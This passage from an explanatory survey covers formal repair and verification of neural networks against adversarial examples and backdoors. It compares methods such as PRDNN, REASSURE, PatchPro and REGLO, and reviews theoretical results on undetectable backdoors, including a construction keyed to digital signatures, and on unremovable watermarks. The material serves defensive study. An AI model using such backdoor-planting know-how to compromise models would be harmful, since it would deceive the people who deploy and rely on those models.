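At [0.7, 1], N2 is 0.035 and N3 is 3.4, so δ must be greater than about 0.459. The condition at [0, 1] is much looser. The passing inputs of class 0 require δ to be below 0.5, so 0.48 works. Satisfying two inequalities is enough to prove the class of every input on the line.

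The repair makes the input X0 easier to attack, which the proof does not show. With the earlier change of 0.1, X0 was in class 0 by a margin of 1.6. With a change of 0.48, the margin is 0.08, so a much smaller change to the input could push it into class 1.

If a neuron did switch on or off partway along the line, PRDNN would divide the line at that point and add another inequality there. A square needs at least four inequalities, one for each corner. The region around an MNIST digit, where each of the 784 pixels can change slightly in either direction, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. PRDNN can therefore give proofs about a line of images, such as one photograph at every brightness between two limits, but not about every small change to that photograph.

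*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* notes that APRNN and REASSURE have the same limitation, because they also impose their conditions at the corners of a region. APRNN uses linear programming, as PRDNN does. REASSURE adds a small network instead of changing weights. A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions, and the same neurons are on for every input in a region. REASSURE's added network corrects the output in the region that contains the failing input. The proof covers that region, but most of the images close to the failing one may lie in other regions, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

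The paper compares these methods on stored PGD examples for three MNIST networks. PRDNN corrected every example in every run, but lowered clean accuracy by as much as 77 points. REASSURE also corrected every example whenever it finished, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. However, it took nearly an hour to repair 100 examples on the larger fully connected network and did not finish with 500. In most cases, repairs by PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE stopped almost none of the new attacks on the repaired networks. The proofs were sound, but they did not cover the inputs the new attacks used.

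CARE did no better against the new attacks and corrected at most 18% of the stored examples, although it had come second in Sun and colleagues' adversarial comparison. The results probably differ partly because Sun and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it matched the attacker's chosen label.

### Proving robustness around an image

PatchPro, the same paper's method, is designed to prove local robustness around a given image, which here means that the predicted class stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than r.

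PatchPro avoids checking corners by working with an upper bound. For each wrong class ℓ, an existing tool called DeepPoly finds numbers α and β such that

F_ℓ(x) − F_c(x) ≤ α·x + β

for every x within the limit, where F_ℓ and F_c are the outputs for the wrong class and the correct one. The largest value of the right-hand side is easy to compute. Each pixel with a positive coefficient goes to the top of its range, and each pixel with a negative one goes to the bottom. If the result is below zero for every wrong class, no permitted change can alter the answer. PatchPro trains a small additional network, called a patch, until this is so. The patch acts only on inputs close to its own image, so it leaves other inputs alone.

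On the MNIST networks, PatchPro repaired up to 1,000 images with no loss of clean accuracy. The proof covers the area around each of those images. For any other input, PatchPro adds the patches for the class that the original network predicts, without proof that they help.

That step is questionable because PatchPro selects patches from the prediction on the unaltered image and keeps them for every altered version, whereas a network in use would receive only the altered version. If the attack had already fooled the original network, PatchPro would select patches for the wrong class. PatchPro's developers suggest using a separate method to detect such inputs and recover their correct class, so protection would also depend on that method.

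The proof also does not extend to larger networks. DeepPoly's bounds become too loose over many layers, so PatchPro starts from a late layer and uses a sample of attacked images to estimate which values can occur there. An attack outside the sample might produce other values, so the guarantee is lost, as PatchPro's developers acknowledge.

### Proving robustness across a region

Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *REGLO*, aim to cover images that the defender has never seen. They call a network f globally robust on a region X if

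‖f(x) − f(x + Δx)‖ ≤ ε

for every input x in X and every permitted change Δx. In this formula, ε limits the change in the output.

If the output changes by more than a limit of 0.5 when the input moves by 0.1, the slope must be greater than 5 somewhere between the two inputs. In a ReLU network, the slope is constant within each linear region, so REGLO can look for regions that are too steep. It then computes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that brings the output change in those regions below the limit. This may make other regions steeper, so REGLO repeats the search and repair until it finds no region that is too steep.

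A complete search proves the property for all of X if the network is piecewise-linear. For other networks, the guarantee allows a larger change in the output, by an amount that grows with the size of the repair.

Global robustness concerns how much the output changes, so a network can be globally robust and still give wrong answers. If all the last layer's weights are zero, the output is the same for every input and the network is perfectly robust. Fu and colleagues use this network in their proof that a repair always exists, and as the starting point for one of their search procedures. They rely on keeping the weight changes small to preserve accuracy.

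REGLO verified its repairs on three small security data sets, which have between 7 and 25 features per input. Each repair took between three seconds and nine minutes. The result was less conclusive on German road signs. For one class of sign, the target was an output change of at most 0.5 when pixels changed by up to 1/255. The repair reduced the largest output change that PGD could find from 5.6 to 0.2, and the proven upper limit from 232.3 to 7.6. The true maximum is therefore between 0.2 and 7.6, so the network may or may not meet the target. That repair lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 97.4%, and the repair for another class lowered it to 90.9%.

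The region was also narrow, because every pixel had to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its values in training images of that class. A real photograph would rarely have every pixel in that range, so even a complete proof would have covered few of the images a car's camera might take. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks are a problem, because existing verification tools handle only moderate sizes and the search for steep regions requires a great deal of computation.

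### What a specification can say about each failure

A proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, and the three failures differ in whether anybody can write one.

For adversarial examples, the property to prove is easy to state. The predicted class must not change when each pixel changes by at most r. This doesn't cover other kinds of attack, such as stickers and rotations. It also only compares the network's answers with its answer on the original image, so a network that labels a cat and every nearby image as a dog satisfies it. To rule this out, the user has to supply the correct label separately.

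A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can require that adding it to an image not change the predicted class. PRDNN could guarantee this for a list of triggered images. Extending the guarantee to all photographs would need a mathematical description of which arrangements of pixels are photographs, which nobody has. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't state the property at all. Robustness within a small radius is no substitute, because a trigger such as a white square changes the image by more than that radius.

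Low accuracy is the hardest of the three problems to specify. To require that the network answer "cat" for every picture of a cat, developers would need a formula that picks out pictures of cats, and that formula would already be a perfect classifier. They have to use labelled examples instead. A constraint solver can guarantee the right answer on a list of examples, but developers can only estimate how the network will do on other pictures, by measuring its accuracy on a separate test set.

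### How far removing backdoors is possible

Even without a specification, one can ask whether some backdoors are impossible to find or remove. The theoretical results depend heavily on what the attacker and defender can do.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), whose work Głuch and colleagues summarise, showed that a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. Inputs with a valid signature trigger the backdoor, and an observer with realistic computing power has practically no chance of finding such an input by trial and error. Their second construction applies to models built on random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input. This backdoor stays hidden even from an observer who can inspect the whole model and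 its training data. Both results assume, like most of cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable, because a defender can treat every network the same way, whether or not it seems to have a backdoor. Głuch and colleagues mention that randomized smoothing may remove such backdoors by accident. This defence adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The noise would probably break a trigger that must match a signature exactly. Plain fine-tuning also weakens backdoors without searching for them, as does Zhao and colleagues' path between networks, but no theorem guarantees that either will succeed.

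Christiano and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who has to detect the attack. The attacker chooses the distribution of the data but can't design the trigger, which has to be a random input from that distribution. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed for exactly those classes of model that are learnable from examples. With limited computing power, the defender can't succeed for some classes, including the class of all circuits of reasonable size (again on cryptographic assumptions).

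Głuch and colleagues' theorem about watermarks, defences and attacks applies only to tasks with two classes. It assumes that the distribution of the data is fixed and that the attacker designs the inputs. The defender receives the full network, and both sides have limited computing power. A defence can succeed either by answering correctly or by flagging the inputs as suspicious.

They prove that if the task has a bounded VC dimension, a defence exists even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. It is finite for simple families of classifiers, but for deep networks it is so large that standard guarantees based on it explain little about how the networks behave.

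Their definition of an unremovable watermark requires that no defender with a given amount of computing power can answer the trigger inputs accurately. It also requires that someone with as much computing power as the watermark's owner can do so by training a separate network from scratch, since otherwise the watermark would not identify a copy. Such a watermark can therefore exist only if the defender has less computing power than the owner. People who repair a network are often in this position because they lack the means to train a new one.
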